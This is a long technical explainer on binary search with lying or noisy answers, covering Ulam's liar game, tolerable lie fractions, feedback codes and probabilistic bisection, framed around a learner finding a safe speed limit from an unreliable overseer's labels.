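| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 14 | 14 or 15 | 21 | 30 |
| 2 | 18 | 18 to 20 | 32 | 50 |
| 3 | 21 | 21 to 24 | 43 | 70 |

The extra k questions may not always be necessary. For Ulam's problem of finding a number between one and a million when one lie is allowed, two mathematicians independently proved that 25 comparison questions are enough, the same number as for unrestricted questions.

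*On the Multi-Interval Ulam-Rényi Game* (2017) studies questions between these two extremes, which ask whether the number falls in one of several ranges. With two lies, questions about two ranges reach the minimum in all but finitely many cases, while questions about a single range generally don't. With three lies, four ranges are enough whenever unrestricted questions can reach the minimum. The benefit over plain comparisons is small for a safety learner, which saves at most three questions on the 1,024-setting dial with three lies.

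### Why lies add to the cost instead of multiplying it

For larger searches, Rivest and colleagues express the cost as

log N + k log log N + O(k log k),

with logarithms to base 2. The first term is the cost of an ordinary search. The last term stands for a quantity that grows no faster than a constant times k log k, whatever the number of settings.

When k is small, most of the extra questions come from the middle term. To be sure of the boundary, the learner has to allow for every possible placement of the false answers. With at most one lie in 14 questions, there are 15 possibilities, since there may be no lie or a lie at any of the 14 places. Telling them apart takes four yes-no answers, which is exactly the number of extra questions in the table. At most two lies in 18 questions can be placed in 172 ways, which takes eight answers to tell apart, and at most three in 21 questions can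 be placed in 1,562 ways, which takes eleven. Since a search has roughly log N questions, locating one lie takes about log log N answers.

Repetition takes (k + 1) log N + k questions because it checks every step of the search against all k lies. Its disadvantage grows with the number of settings. Allowing for one lie requires four extra questions for about a thousand settings, five for about a million and six for about a billion, while repeating each question until two answers agree adds 11, 21 and 31.

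The number of extra questions per lie also falls as more lies are allowed. Pelc gives the minimums for Ulam's problem with a million numbers as 25, 29, 33, 36, 40, 43, 46 and 49 questions for one to eight lies. For k lies, where k is at least nine, the minimum is 3k + 26, so each further lie adds three questions. Berlekamp had already shown that the ratio of questions to lies approaches three as the number of lies grows and the number of settings stays fixed.

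The formula with log log N overstates the number of comparisons needed in that range. Long (1992) proved in *Sorting and Searching With a Faulty Comparison Oracle* that the algorithm of Rivest and colleagues needs only O(log N + k) comparisons, so allowing even log N lies lengthens the search by only a constant factor. The bound assumes that the limit on lies stays fixed however many questions the learner asks. If the limit rises with the number of questions, each additional check can bring new lies.

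False answers that come close together require even fewer extra questions. An overseer who looks away for a moment may get three answers in a row wrong and all the others right. In *The Interval Liar Game*, Doerr, Lengler and Steurer analyse the case where all the lies fall within k consecutive questions. Their strategy handles 1,024 settings in at most 17 questions when k is three, compared with 21 when the three lies may fall anywhere. The learner needn't know when the lapse happened, but it must know how long a lapse can last. The strategy also uses unrestricted yes-no questions.

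### The same problem as sending a message

In the engineering version of the game, a sender knows a message, which corresponds to the boundary, and transmits it to a receiver one bit at a time over a line that may flip some of the bits. Each bit is an answer, and a flipped bit is a lie. The receiver is the learner, and it sends each next question back over a line that makes no errors.

Pelc gives the example of a spacecraft with a weak transmitter and a base on Earth with a strong one. If both sides know the search strategy, the base doesn't need to send its questions. It can repeat each bit it receives, and the spacecraft can work out the next question. Every search strategy that works despite k lies is therefore a code that corrects k errors, and vice versa. *List Decoding Bounds for Binary Codes with Noiseless Feedback* (2024) uses this equivalence to turn results about codes into results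 about searching.

Ordinary error-correcting codes have no return line, so the sender fixes the whole sequence in advance, as when a learner asks all its questions in one batch. To correct k errors, any two sequences in the code must differ in at least 2k + 1 places, so that a sequence with up to k errors is still closer to the original than to any other. Richard Hamming's work around 1950 had already established the counting bound for such codes, and Berlekamp proved that the bound still holds with a perfect return line.

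With one lie, choosing each question in light of earlier answers saves at most one question over fixing them all in advance. Hamming's codes reach the bound whenever the number of settings is a power of two, so the learner could write down all 14 questions for 1,024 settings in advance. Ten would ask for the setting's binary digits, and the other four would ask whether the number of 1s among certain digits is odd. Adaptive questions first help at 21 settings, where they need eight questions and a single batch needs nine. With two lies and 1,024 settings, the learner can match the fully adaptive minimum of 18 questions using two batches, first the ten digit questions and then the other eight.

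None of this applies when the overseer can judge only one speed at a time. Dhagat and colleagues show that, to tolerate k lies, a single batch of comparison questions must include each of the 1,023 possible questions 2k + 1 times. For one lie, that is 3,069 questions, while a learner that waits for each answer before asking the next question needs at most 15.

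## What fraction of lies makes the boundary impossible to find?

A learner that knows the number of lies can always find the boundary by asking more questions, because in a long search each further lie adds only about three questions. This becomes a problem when the number of lies grows with the number of questions. If one answer in three is false, every three extra questions make up for one lie but bring a new one, so the learner makes no progress. In Ulam's search among a million numbers, for example, k lies require 3k + 26 questions. If the lies are a fraction r of all Q questions, then k = rQ and Q = 26/(1 − 3r). That comes to 260 questions when r is 30% and 2,600 when it is 33%, and the equation has no solution when r is one third.

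Spencer and Winkler (1992), in *Three Thresholds for a Liar*, showed that the fraction of lies a learner can tolerate depends on the rules the liar has to follow. The threshold is 1/4 if the liar sees all the questions before answering, 1/3 if each question can depend on earlier answers and only the total number of lies is limited, and 1/2 if the limit also applies to the answers given so far at every point. Below the threshold, a learner who may ask any yes-no question needs a number of questions proportional to log N for N settings. Above it, no number of questions guarantees success once there are enough settings, though a learner may still find the boundary if the overseer's mistakes happen to be harmless.

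Parts of this were already known. Berlekamp had found the 1/3 threshold in his thesis, and Pelc had found the 1/4 threshold while working on a problem about codes.

### Batches fail above one quarter

In a batch, the liar can choose two possible limits, say 300 and 700, and try to make them look equally good. The liar truthfully answers the questions that have the same answer under both limits. For the rest, the liar answers half as if the limit were 300 and half as if it were 700. If the number of questions in each half is within the cap on lies, the learner cannot tell which limit is right.

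The liar therefore looks for the pair of settings separated by the fewest questions. A question that puts 512 of the 1,024 settings on each side separates 262,144 of the 523,776 possible pairs, or 50.05%, and a less even question separates fewer. So in any batch, some pair is separated by at most 50.05% of the questions. Lying on half of those questions takes at most about 25.02% of the answers. This figure approaches 25% as the number of settings grows. Coding theorists call this the Plotkin bound.

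When the fraction r of lies is below one quarter, the learner needs a batch of questions in which each pair of settings is separated by more than a fraction 2r of the questions. The learner can build one by asking about randomly chosen groups of settings. Each question has an even chance of separating any given pair, so in a long enough batch, nearly half of the questions separate each pair. The necessary length grows only with log N. The learner then picks the setting that conflicts with the fewest answers.

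When exactly one quarter of the answers can be lies, the learner can still find the right setting, but the number of questions must grow in proportion to N, the number of settings. For 1,024 settings, the learner can ask 1,023 questions, each about whether a different subset of the setting's ten binary digits contains an odd number of 1s. The true answers for any two settings differ on 512 of these questions. The liar would need 256 lies to make a wrong setting fit the answers as well as the right one, but the cap allows only 255.

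### Adaptive questions fail at one third

An adaptive learner doesn't show the liar the later questions, but a liar who may falsify a third of the answers can still keep the learner from finding the limit. *List Decoding Bounds for Binary Codes with Noiseless Feedback* proves this with only three settings, say 200, 500 and 800. For each setting, the liar counts the answers that would be false if that setting were the limit. Any yes-no question divides the three settings into two groups, so the liar can always choose an answer that adds to at most one count. The liar does this until the second-lowest count reaches a third of all the questions, then answers as if the setting with that count were the limit.

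Suppose the learner has 30 questions, up to ten answers may be false, and the learner alternates between asking about 300 and about 600. The liar answers "safe" at 300, which contradicts a limit of 200, and "unsafe" at 600, which contradicts a limit of 800. After 20 questions, ten answers contradict 200, ten contradict 800, and none contradict 500. For the last ten questions, the liar answers as if the limit were 200. At most ten answers then contradict 500, so the limit may be 500, with up to ten lies at the end, or 200, with ten lies earlier.

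The liar's strategy works whatever the learner asks. Suppose the liar changes tactics after T of the Q questions. At that point the three counts add up to at most T, and two of them are at least Q/3, so the lowest is at most T − 2Q/3. The remaining Q − T questions can raise it to at most Q/3. Three settings are enough for the liar to win when Q is a multiple of three. Spencer and Winkler proved that with five or more settings, the liar wins for every Q.

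Their strategy for a learner facing fewer lies ranks all the settings by how many answers have counted against them, fewest first, and asks whether the limit is among those with odd ranks. Each answer then counts against either the second setting or the first and third. Early on, when many settings are tied, a setting whose count has just risen may be replaced in the lowest three by another. After that, the sum of the three lowest counts rises by about one per question.

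The third-lowest count must eventually pass the cap of rQ, say at question T. At that point, the two lowest counts add up to about T − rQ. Each of the remaining Q − T questions adds one to their total, because the first and second settings are always in different groups, so the total ends at about (1 − r)Q. If both settings were within the cap, the total would be at most 2rQ. When r is below one third, 1 − r is greater than 2r, so at least one of the two settings is over the cap and the learner can reject it.

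The learner can ask its questions in a few large batches instead of revising its plan after every answer. *Binary Error-Correcting Codes with Minimal Noiseless Feedback* (2022) proves this in terms of codes, showing that a fixed number of rounds of feedback is enough for any given error rate below one third, however long the message. The learner needs more batches as the fraction of lies approaches one third.

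### Shortlists above one third

A learner facing more lies than this may still narrow the hypothesis set to a few settings. *List Decoding Bounds* proves that Spencer and Winkler's ranking strategy always leaves at most two candidates if the rate of lies is below 3/7, or about 43%, and that no strategy can do this at higher rates. The 3/7 limit comes from a liar who keeps seven settings possible instead of three. For any question, one of the two answers counts against at most three of the seven, and the liar gives that answer.

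With fifteen settings, by the same argument, no learner can guarantee a shortlist of three when the lie rate exceeds 7/15 (46.7%). The ranking strategy stops working at a slightly lower lie rate, 31/67 (46.3%), and nobody knows whether another strategy does better.

Comparison questions are also enough to produce a shortlist. In *Comparison-based search in the presence of errors*, Borgstrom and Kosaraju (1993) showed that at any lie rate below one half, a number of comparisons proportional to log N reduces the candidates to a set whose size doesn't depend on N. For a safety boundary, this shortlist can be useful by itself because it contains the true limit. A machine that keeps to the lowest candidate is safe, although it may run much more slowly than necessary.

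### One half when the cap applies throughout

In the 30-question example, the learner couldn't tell a liar who lied early from one who lied late. A prefix-bounded budget of one third removes that difficulty by limiting lies to a third of the answers given so far, so at most six of the first 20 can be false. A limit of 200 would require ten of them to be false, so the learner can reject it. A limit of 500 is still possible, with all ten lies at the end. Aslam and Dhagat point out in *Searching in the Presence of Linearly Bounded Errors* that this rule still allows all the errors to come in the last few answers.

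That makes the liar weaker and raises the threshold to one half. At one half, the liar needs only three settings. The liar answers the first question so that at least two of them have a count of zero, and must then keep both counts within half of the answers so far. Whenever a question separates these two settings, the liar alternates which one the answer counts against. After two questions, at most one of the settings has a count of one, and after three, each has a count of at most one. Neither count ever exceeds the cap.

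If the fraction of lies is capped at some r below one half, a learner can settle any question by repeating it. Suppose it has asked q questions and then asks a new one m times. One of the two answers comes up at least m/2 times. If m/2 is greater than r(q + m), the cap doesn't allow that many lies, so that answer must be true. This takes slightly more than 2rq/(1 − 2r) repetitions. If r is 40%, a learner that has asked 100 questions needs about 400 repetitions to settle the next one.

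Repetition therefore makes bisection possible at any rate below one half, but each step multiplies the total number of questions by about 1/(1 − 2r). At 40%, the total grows fivefold with each step, and nearly ten-million-fold over the ten steps needed for 1,024 settings. Pelc's 1989 strategy for comparisons required this many questions at rates of one third or more, and he asked whether a number proportional to log N could be enough.

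Aslam and Dhagat reduced the number of questions needed. Their learner also repeats the question at the midpoint of the remaining candidates, but it counts the answers that contradict each setting and discards a setting as soon as its count exceeds the cap. Earlier answers still count, so later steps need fewer repetitions. Each halving of the candidates multiplies the total number of questions by at most about 1/(1 − r), so at a 40% lie rate, ten halvings multiply it by at most about 165. The total grows as N raised to the power log₂(1/(1 − r)). This exponent is less than 1 for every rate below one half, so the total grows more slowly than N but still much faster than log N.

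Borgstrom and Kosaraju closed the gap with a method that uses O(log N) comparisons at any lie rate below one half. The weighted search for a fixed number of lies works poorly here when one setting fits the answers much better than the others, because that setting holds most of the weight and no comparison can divide the weight evenly. In their remedy, called virtual advance, whenever an answer favours one of the two settings next to the cut, the learner adds an invented lie to that setting's count. This stops the setting from dominating the weights.

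Invented lies could make the learner reject the true limit, so it puts aside any setting that collects too many of them and checks those settings later. In *A Framework for Searching in Graphs in the Presence of Errors*, Dereniowski, Tiegel and colleagues (2018) work out how many settings their version puts aside. Each question adds only one invented lie, so few settings can collect many. At a lie rate of 40%, the learner puts aside at most 20, whether the dial has a thousand settings or a billion. It then bisects this short list, repeating each question. Repetition still multiplies the number of questions at every step, but the number of steps now depends only on the lie rate.

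For a lie rate of r = (1 − ε)/2, the total is O(log N/ε⁴) comparisons. The factor 1/ε⁴ is 625 at a lie rate of 40% and 10,000 at 45%, so the bound becomes large well before the rate reaches one half.

### Trusted and discarded answers

Dhagat and colleagues proved that, under a proportional budget, comparisons also work at any rate of lies below one third. They first give a strategy for slightly more powerful questions, which ask whether the limit is in a particular block. The blocks are the whole dial, its halves, the halves of those halves, and so on.

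The learner keeps a list of trusted answers, each placing the limit in a smaller block than the one before. Suppose the limit is 700 and the overseer falsely says that it is between 0 and 511. The learner trusts this answer and asks about 0 to 255. The overseer says "no", so the learner asks about 256 to 511, and the overseer says "no" again. The three answers can't all be true, so the learner discards them and goes back to the whole dial. The lie wastes three questions, whereas it left plain bisection 189 settings from the limit.

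Once the learner has narrowed the search to a single setting, it keeps querying that setting. It adds each "yes" to the trusted answers and uses each "no" to cancel an earlier "yes".

Each group of discarded answers contains at most three answers and at least one lie. If at most rQ of the Q answers are lies, the learner discards at most 3rQ answers and keeps at least (1 − 3r)Q. It may have to ask about both halves of a block to gain one trusted answer, so it gains at least half that many trusted answers. It needs about log N of them to narrow N settings to one, from which Dhagat and colleagues derive a total of (2 log N + 1)/(1 − 3r) questions. If the final setting were wrong, the "yes" answers still supporting it would all be lies. Together with at least one lie in each discarded group, they would exceed the limit of rQ lies.

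Comparisons complicate the method because each one fixes only one end of a block, so the learner needs two answers to trust a block. A contradiction can involve those two answers plus the one about the midpoint and the newest one. If each lie can invalidate four answers, the strategy works only when the fraction of lies, r, is below one quarter, and it then takes 2(log N + 1)/(1 − 4r) questions.

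To restore the limit of one third, the learner halves the block less often. At each block size, it collects 2/(1 − 3r) pairs of answers, rounded up, before halving. This means three pairs when r is 10% and 20 pairs when r is 30%. Most contradictions then involve only three answers. The extra confirmations raise the bound to 8 log N/(1 − 3r)².

Dereniowski and colleagues use a weighted search to improve this by a constant factor. Their bound is 4 ln N/ε² comparisons when r = (1 − ε)/3. For 1,024 settings, the bounds are as follows:

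| Strategy | 10% of answers false | 30% of answers false |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about nested blocks | 30 | 210 |
| Comparisons, each block confirmed once | 37 | no guarantee |
| Comparisons, each block confirmed repeatedly | 164 | 8,000 |
| Comparisons, weighted search | about 57 | about 2,770 |

These upper bounds are far too high when 10% of answers can be lies. A learner that decides in advance to ask only 15 questions faces at most one lie, since 10% of 15 is 1.5. The strategy for a fixed budget of one lie finds the limit among 1,024 settings in at most 15 comparisons. The formulas are more useful at rates close to one third, where they prove that a search is possible and show how quickly the number of comparisons may rise. Pelc also reports a strategy by Albers and Damaschke in which the number of comparisons per halving approaches one as the rate of lies approaches zero.

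### A fixed batch of comparisons

The learner loses nearly all of this tolerance if it has to choose its comparisons in advance. Dhagat and colleagues prove that Q comparisons in a single batch can find the limit among N settings only if

N ≤ Q/(2⌊rQ⌋ + 1) + 1,

where ⌊rQ⌋ is the number of lies allowed, rounded down. In a large batch, this is about 1/(2r) + 1. At a rate of 1%, the learner can tell about 51 settings apart, and more questions don't help because the number of lies rises with them. Batches of fewer than 100 questions escape this limit because 1% of them is less than one lie.

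In the proof, the liar concentrates all the lies on one point. There are N − 1 different comparisons, so if N is larger than the formula allows, some comparison must appear in the batch at most 2⌊rQ⌋ times. Suppose that comparison is whether setting 700 is safe. The liar answers "safe" for every setting below 700, "unsafe" for every setting above it, and each answer half the time for 700. Limits of 699 and 700 then both fit the answers with at most ⌊rQ⌋ lies, and no other comparison in the batch can distinguish them.

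The learner can succeed whenever N satisfies the formula, because it can then ask for each comparison 2⌊rQ⌋ + 1 times and take the majority answer.

The fraction of lies a learner can tolerate therefore depends on which questions it may ask and when. The table gives the highest fractions it can tolerate for 1,024 settings over a long series of questions. The middle row follows from bounds that Dhagat and colleagues prove for learners who can ask only about single binary digits.

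| Questions allowed | Batch | Adaptive, proportional budget | Adaptive, prefix-bounded budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any yes-no question | 25% | 33% | 50% |
| Single binary digits | 5% | 9% | 50% |
| Comparisons | 0.05% | 33% | 50% |

The 0.05% threshold applies to finding the exact limit, and in the proof the learner misses by only one setting. A learner can still find an approximate limit when more of the labels are false. Suppose a company collects 100,000 labels, spread evenly over the 1,023 comparisons, and 1% of them are false. Each comparison then has about 98 labels. The liar needs about 49 lies to produce a tie at one comparison, so 1,000 lies are enough for ties at about 20 neighbouring comparisons. The learner can still be sure of the limit to within about 20 settings, or 2% of the dial.

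If the company's labels had not been evenly spread and few had fallen near the true limit, the same 1,000 lies could have produced a much wider gap. Like the company's labels, preference datasets are fixed before training, though their questions don't lie along a single line.

### An overseer who can say "that's it"

Dereniowski and colleagues also prove a bound that seems to contradict the threshold of one third. The learner searches for a target among n points connected by links. It names a point, and the overseer either confirms that this is the target or indicates a neighbouring point on a shortest route to the target. If at most a fraction r of all replies are false, and the learner knows r, it can find the target in at most log n/(1 − H(r)) queries for any r below one half. Here H(r) = −r log r − (1 − r) log(1 − r) is the entropy, and logarithms are to base 2. For 1,024 points, the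 bound is about 19 queries when r is 10%, 84 when it is 30% and 344 when it is 40%.

This is a proportional budget, so the liar may place the lies anywhere. They call it "linearly bounded", although Aslam and Dhagat had used that name for the prefix-bounded rule. The difference is in the replies. On the dial, the overseer can answer a proposed limit of 500 with "too high", "too low" or "that's it".

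With yes-no answers, the liar could always find a reply that counted against only one of the three settings 200, 500 and 800. If the learner instead keeps proposing 500, each of the three possible replies fits one setting and counts against the other two. After t queries, the three counts total 2t. None can exceed t, so the two lowest total at least t, and the larger of those two is at least t/2. That is over the cap for any lie rate below one half.

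When Dereniowski and colleagues restrict the overseer to saying which end of a link is closer to the target, their guarantee holds only if the fraction of lies is below 1/(Δ + 1), where Δ is the largest number of links at any point. Each setting between a dial's two extremes has two neighbours, so Δ is 2 and the threshold is again one third.

In the paper's search for the three-way case, every setting starts with a weight of 1, and each reply that counts against a setting divides its weight by (1 − r)/r. The learner always proposes the weighted median, the point with the smallest total weighted distance to all the others. When r is 30%, the divisor is 7/3, and the total weight falls by about 29% per query on average. After 84 queries, the total is smaller than the weight of one setting with 25 replies against it, the most the cap allows, so at most one setting can still be within the cap.

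The result also covers corrections that don't involve a dial. For example, a system may show a user a ranked list, and the user may swap two adjacent items that are in the wrong order. Each possible order of the list is a point, and each swap is a link between two points. Ten items have 3,628,800 possible orders, but the bound is only about 41 corrections if 10% of the corrections may be false.

Someone who watches a machine run at setting 500 can usually say whether that speed is safe, but not whether it is the highest safe speed. The learner could work this out from two comparisons, at 500 and 501. One false comparison would make the three-way reply wrong, so if a fraction r of the comparisons are false, up to 2r of the replies could be false. The bound requires 2r to be below one half, so this method works only if fewer than a quarter of the comparisons are false, which is a lower limit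 than when the learner uses the comparisons directly.

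## How much cheaper are random mistakes than deliberate ones?

If a liar can falsify 40% of the answers and choose when to do so, no series of yes-no questions is guaranteed to find the boundary. If the overseer instead errs at random 40% of the time, the learner can find the boundary with any level of confidence short of certainty. This is possible whenever p, the chance that an answer is false, is below one half. With 1,024 settings, the learner needs about 19 questions at p = 0.1 and 344 at p = 0.4, plus more for high confidence.

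Random mistakes don't always take fewer comparisons to overcome than deliberate ones. If a liar can falsify at most 10% of answers, 15 comparisons are enough, because at most one answer can be false. With random errors at the same rate, two or more of the 15 answers are false 45% of the time. Random mistakes take fewer comparisons at higher error rates.

### A probability for every setting

In 1963 Horstein described a method now known as probabilistic bisection. He wanted to send a number over an unreliable line when the sender can see what arrives (Emamjomeh-Zadeh, Kempe and Singhal, 2017, *Deterministic and Probabilistic Binary Search in Graphs*).

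For the speed dial, the learner starts by giving every setting a probability of 1/1,024. It asks about the median, the point with half the probability on each side. It then multiplies the probability of each setting the answer favours by 2(1 − p), and the probability of each other setting by 2p. This is Bayes' rule for an even split, and the probabilities still add up to 1.

Suppose p is 0.1, so the two multipliers are 1.8 and 0.2. The highest safe setting is again 700, and the overseer's first answer, "unsafe" at 512, is false. The lower half of the dial now has 90% of the probability and the upper half has 10%.

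The median is now near 284. The overseer truthfully answers "safe", which makes a limit at 284 or above more likely. The probability that the limit is between 0 and 283 falls from 50% to 10%, while the probability for 284 to 511 rises from 40% to 72% and for the upper half from 10% to 18%. The next two questions, at 411 and 481, also get the answer "safe", and the upper half's probability rises to 32% and then 58%. The fifth question is at 585, back in the half that contains the true limit.

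The false answer cut setting 700's probability to a fifth. Three true answers multiplied it by 1.8³, or about 5.8, which more than made up for the error. The questions are almost the same as in Berlekamp's weighted search, but here no setting is ever ruled out, so a second or third false answer would also only delay the learner.

### What one noisy answer is worth

A true answer multiplies the probability of the true setting by 2(1 − p), and a false one multiplies it by 2p. The average number of doublings per question is therefore

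(1 − p) log 2(1 − p) + p log 2p = 1 − H(p),

where H is the entropy from the previous section and logarithms are to base 2. At p = 0.1, this is 0.9 × 0.848 − 0.1 × 2.322 = 0.531. The true setting needs ten doublings to get from 1/1,024 to nearly 1, which takes about 10/0.531 = 19 questions. The general formula, log N/(1 − H(p)), matches the bound that Dereniowski and colleagues proved for an overseer who can say "that's it".

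No other way of choosing questions can reduce the basic number needed. Gretta and Price (2023) prove this in *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* by treating the search as a message sent over an unreliable line, as Berlekamp did. Claude Shannon proved that a line that flips each bit with probability p carries at most 1 − H(p) bits per use, even if the sender sees what arrives. Identifying one of 1,024 settings takes ten bits.

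Near p = 0.5, the basic number of questions grows with the inverse square of the margin, 0.5 − p, so halving the margin quadruples it. *Accelerated Algorithms for Stochastic Monotone Inclusions with Fixed Queries* (2026) uses such a search to prove how many noisy samples certain optimisation problems require. With M settings and answers that are right with probability 1/2 + 1/(8M), the search takes on the order of M² log M questions. If M is 1,024, answers are right 50.012% of the time, and the basic number of questions is about 230 million.

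### What a liar gains by choosing where to lie

If a liar may falsify a fraction f of q answers, there are about 2^(H(f)q) ways to place the lies. The counting bound for a fixed number of lies then requires N × 2^(H(f)q) to be at most 2^q, which again gives at least log N/(1 − H(f)) questions. Letting the liar choose which answers to falsify therefore doesn't raise this lower bound, but it can stop the learner from reaching it.

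Wu and Wagner (2021) give the exact results in *A Practical Coding Scheme for the BSC with Feedback*. The BSC is the binary symmetric channel, a line that flips bits. If the learner may ask any yes-no question, it can reach the counting bound in long searches when f is at most (3 − √5)/4, or about 19%. Above that, it needs log N/(0.694(1 − 3f)) questions, a number that grows without limit as f approaches one third. The table applies these long-run rates to 1,024 settings.

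| False answers | Random errors | Liar who chooses where to lie |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19 | 19 |
| 20% | 36 | 36 |
| 30% | 84 | 144 |
| 33% | 118 | 1,440 |
| 40% | 344 | impossible |

The second formula comes from a strategy called the rubber method. The learner gives each setting a 15-digit binary code with no two 0s in a row. There are 1,597 such codes, enough for 1,024 settings. The learner then repeatedly asks whether its record of the code so far is correct *and* the next digit is a 1. After a lie, the record is wrong, so the overseer answers "no" until the learner corrects it. Two "no" answers in a row can't belong to any code, so the learner erases both and the answer before them.

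Each lie therefore wastes at most three answers. With 150 questions and up to 45 lies, at least 15 answers are left, enough for the whole code. The 0.694 in the formula is the number of bits per digit in a long code without two 0s in a row.

Lies do more damage than random mistakes at the end of the search, when an adversary can use them to keep the last few candidates tied. A learner that accepts a shortlist instead of a single answer avoids this problem. *Efficient and rate-optimal list-decoding in the presence of minimal feedback* (2025) notes that the best possible rate for producing a shortlist is 1 − H(f) even when an adversary places the errors, so the learner needs roughly as many signals as it would with random noise.

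Asking questions in a batch is also less of a handicap when the errors are random. No batch works against the liar when f is above one quarter, but Wu and Wagner point out that feedback doesn't increase the capacity of a line with random errors. A learner that may ask any yes-no question can therefore choose all its questions in advance and still need only roughly the same number. This doesn't help when the overseer can judge only one speed at a time, because a batch must still include all 1,023 comparisons, each several times.

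### From the basic cost to a confident answer

In 1974 Burnashev and Zigangirov adapted Horstein's method to separate settings, where an exact median may not exist. They proved that a learner can find the limit with error probability δ using, on average, at most

[log N + log(1/δ) + log((1 − p)/p)]/(1 − H(p))

comparisons. For 1,024 settings and 99% confidence, that is about 37 questions at p = 0.1, 67 at 0.2, 150 at 0.3 and 593 at 0.4.

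Their paper was in Russian, and Ben-Or and Hassidim probably didn't know of it when they published essentially the same algorithm in 2008. *Noisy searching* (Dereniowski, Łukasiewicz and Uznański, 2021) identifies two flaws in the 2008 proof. First, the proof divides the total information needed by the average gain per question, which is not valid without further argument. Second, it treats the answers to questions in one part of the range as independent coin tosses, although earlier answers determine which questions fall there.

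Their own algorithm repeats each question for a while before choosing a new one, and saves the setting closest to each cut to check later. This limits the number of questions in every search, not just the average number. For fixed δ, the limit is the basic number of questions plus terms that grow more slowly than log N.

*Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (Gu and Xu, 2023) gives the exact long-run number of questions a learner needs to reach a given confidence. To be sure that the limit is 700, the learner has to check two comparisons, that 700 is safe and that 701 is unsafe. If each answer is wrong with probability p, checking one comparison to within an error probability δ takes about log(1/δ)/[(1 − 2p) log((1 − p)/p)] questions. At p = 0.1, making an error ten times less likely takes 2.6 more questions across the two comparisons, compared with 6.3 in the 1974 bound. For 1,024 settings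 and 99% confidence, the paper's formula for the whole search gives about 24 questions, but it leaves out smaller terms that matter in such a short search.

The formula also multiplies the basic number of questions by 1 − δ. When δ is 0.01, for example, the learner is allowed to be wrong 1% of the time, so it can skip the search and guess 1% of the time. Gretta and Price call their version of this trick "silly". The trick lowers the average number of questions without shortening any search the learner does run.

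In their main result, Gu and Xu show that sorting n items at p = 0.1 takes a minimum of about 2.28 n log n comparisons. Earlier work had only placed the coefficient between 1.88 and 6.21. Inserting the items one at a time with a noisy binary search can't reach this minimum, because every insertion would need two very reliable checks.

A simple baseline for comparison is plain bisection with each question repeated. At p = 0.1, asking each of the ten questions nine times and taking the majority gives 99% confidence for 90 questions. Repeating each question only until one answer leads by four takes fewer questions, about 50 on average, and fails 0.15% of the time. The 1974 bound for the same confidence is 42. *The Root Finding Problem Revisited* (2025) uses a similar rule for numerical measurements, staying at each midpoint until the running total is clearly positive or negative.

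The advantage of probabilistic bisection over repetition grows slowly with the number of settings, N. Repetition needs more questions by a factor of about log log N, because a longer search has more steps that could go wrong. In simulations with 40% of answers false, Gretta and Price's method beat repetition only above about 1,000 settings, and at a billion settings repetition needed 2.3 times as many questions. Two algorithms that Karp and Kleinberg published in 2007 avoid the log log N factor in theory, but both did worse than repetition in these tests. Gretta and Price estimate that the better one would beat repetition only when N exceeds 10 to the power of 10¹¹.

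Searching an ordered dial is a favourable case because noise multiplies the number of questions only by a constant. Gu, Li and Xu (2026), in *A Unified Lower Bound on the Noisy Query Complexity of Boolean Functions*, study problems without such an order. If the overseer judges n separate actions with random errors, finding out whether any action is unsafe takes a number of questions proportional to n. Finding out how many are unsafe, or even whether that number is odd, takes on the order of n log n questions, because one uncorrected error changes the result.

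The general bound depends on a problem's influence I, the average number of facts that would each change the result if that fact alone were different. Any method needs at least a constant times I log I noisy questions, which proves a conjecture from *Tight Bounds for Noisy Computation of High-Influence Functions, Connectivity, and Threshold* (2025). Before this, the only lower bound that applied to every yes-no problem was the number of questions needed without noise. The constant depends on p and isn't given, so the theorem shows how the bound grows with I but not how many questions a particular task needs.

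### When the overseer errs most near the limit

In Karp and Kleinberg's model, the overseer can err more often near the limit. Each speed has its own unknown probability of being called "unsafe", and the only assumption is that this probability never falls as the speed rises. The learner looks for a speed where the probability is within ε of a target, such as 50%. Toxicologists face the same problem when they look for the dose that kills half of a group of animals.

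Suppose the overseer is wrong half the time at the limit, 40% of the time four settings away, 27% ten settings away and 5% thirty settings away. Finding the exact limit is hopeless, because the answers there carry no information. Finding a setting within about ten of it takes a baseline of 62 questions, and getting within four takes about 350.

These query counts assume an overseer who is equally unreliable everywhere, with the error rate found at the edge of the accepted range. Gretta and Price show that a learner doesn't need more queries than this, apart from smaller terms. It may need nearly as many even if answers far from the limit are much clearer, because their algorithm doesn't take advantage of clear answers. They leave how to do so as an open problem.

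When the error rate varies between settings, the learner also has to use its probabilities differently. If answers are almost random for many settings near the limit, no single setting becomes much more probable than the rest. Karp and Kleinberg handle this with smaller updates, which slow the search. At a 40% error rate, their multipliers are about 1.06 and 0.94 instead of 1.2 and 0.8. Gretta and Price keep the full updates and look at which settings the learner has asked about. They prove that a certain share of its questions must be about acceptable settings, so the learner sorts the settings it asked about, picks a few at regular intervals and tests those.

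The difference is even larger when the limit lies on a continuous dial. If the overseer errs at a fixed rate, the estimate's expected distance from the limit shrinks exponentially with the number of questions. Emamjomeh-Zadeh and colleagues describe a result for overseers who lie or decline to answer more often near the limit, where the guaranteed bound on the error shrinks only as a power of that number.

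*Enhancing Binary Search via Overlapping Partitions* (Buyukkalayci, Karakas and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler method. After each answer, the learner keeps the favoured half plus a strip just across the cut. If every answer leaves 60% of the range instead of 50%, reducing the range by a factor of 1,024 takes 14 steps instead of 10. The strip protects against a misjudgement close to the cut, such as "unsafe" at 695 when the limit is 700. It wouldn't protect against "unsafe" at 512, which is more likely to be an accidental answer than a misjudgement.

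### When repetition gets the same wrong answer

A learner that assumes errors are independent becomes more certain of a persistent error each time it repeats the question. At an error rate of p = 0.1, nine identical wrong answers would make the wrong half of the dial look about 390 million times more likely to be right than wrong.

If each comparison has an independent 10% chance of being permanently wrong, bisection with ten comparisons finds the exact limit only 35% of the time, even if it repeats them.

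The learner does better if it asks about neighbouring settings instead. But even if it makes all 1,023 comparisons, it can't be sure of the exact limit. The true limit remains a best fit to the answers only if wrong answers never outnumber right ones, counting outward from it in either direction. The chance of this is 8/9 on each side, so the learner names the exact limit at most 79% of the time.

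Persistent errors reduce precision more than they increase the number of questions needed. The search method in *An Optimal Sorting Algorithm for Persistent Random Comparison Faults* replaces each repeated comparison with one or more comparisons to nearby items. For any fixed error rate below one half, its running time on N items is still proportional to log N, and with high probability it ends within a constant times log N places of the correct position.

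This depends on neighbouring errors being independent. If the instructions don't mention wet floors, a rater may misjudge every setting from 600 to 700 in the same way. Asking about 650 then won't reveal the mistake at 640, and the learner finds the limit the rater has in mind instead of the one the designer wanted.

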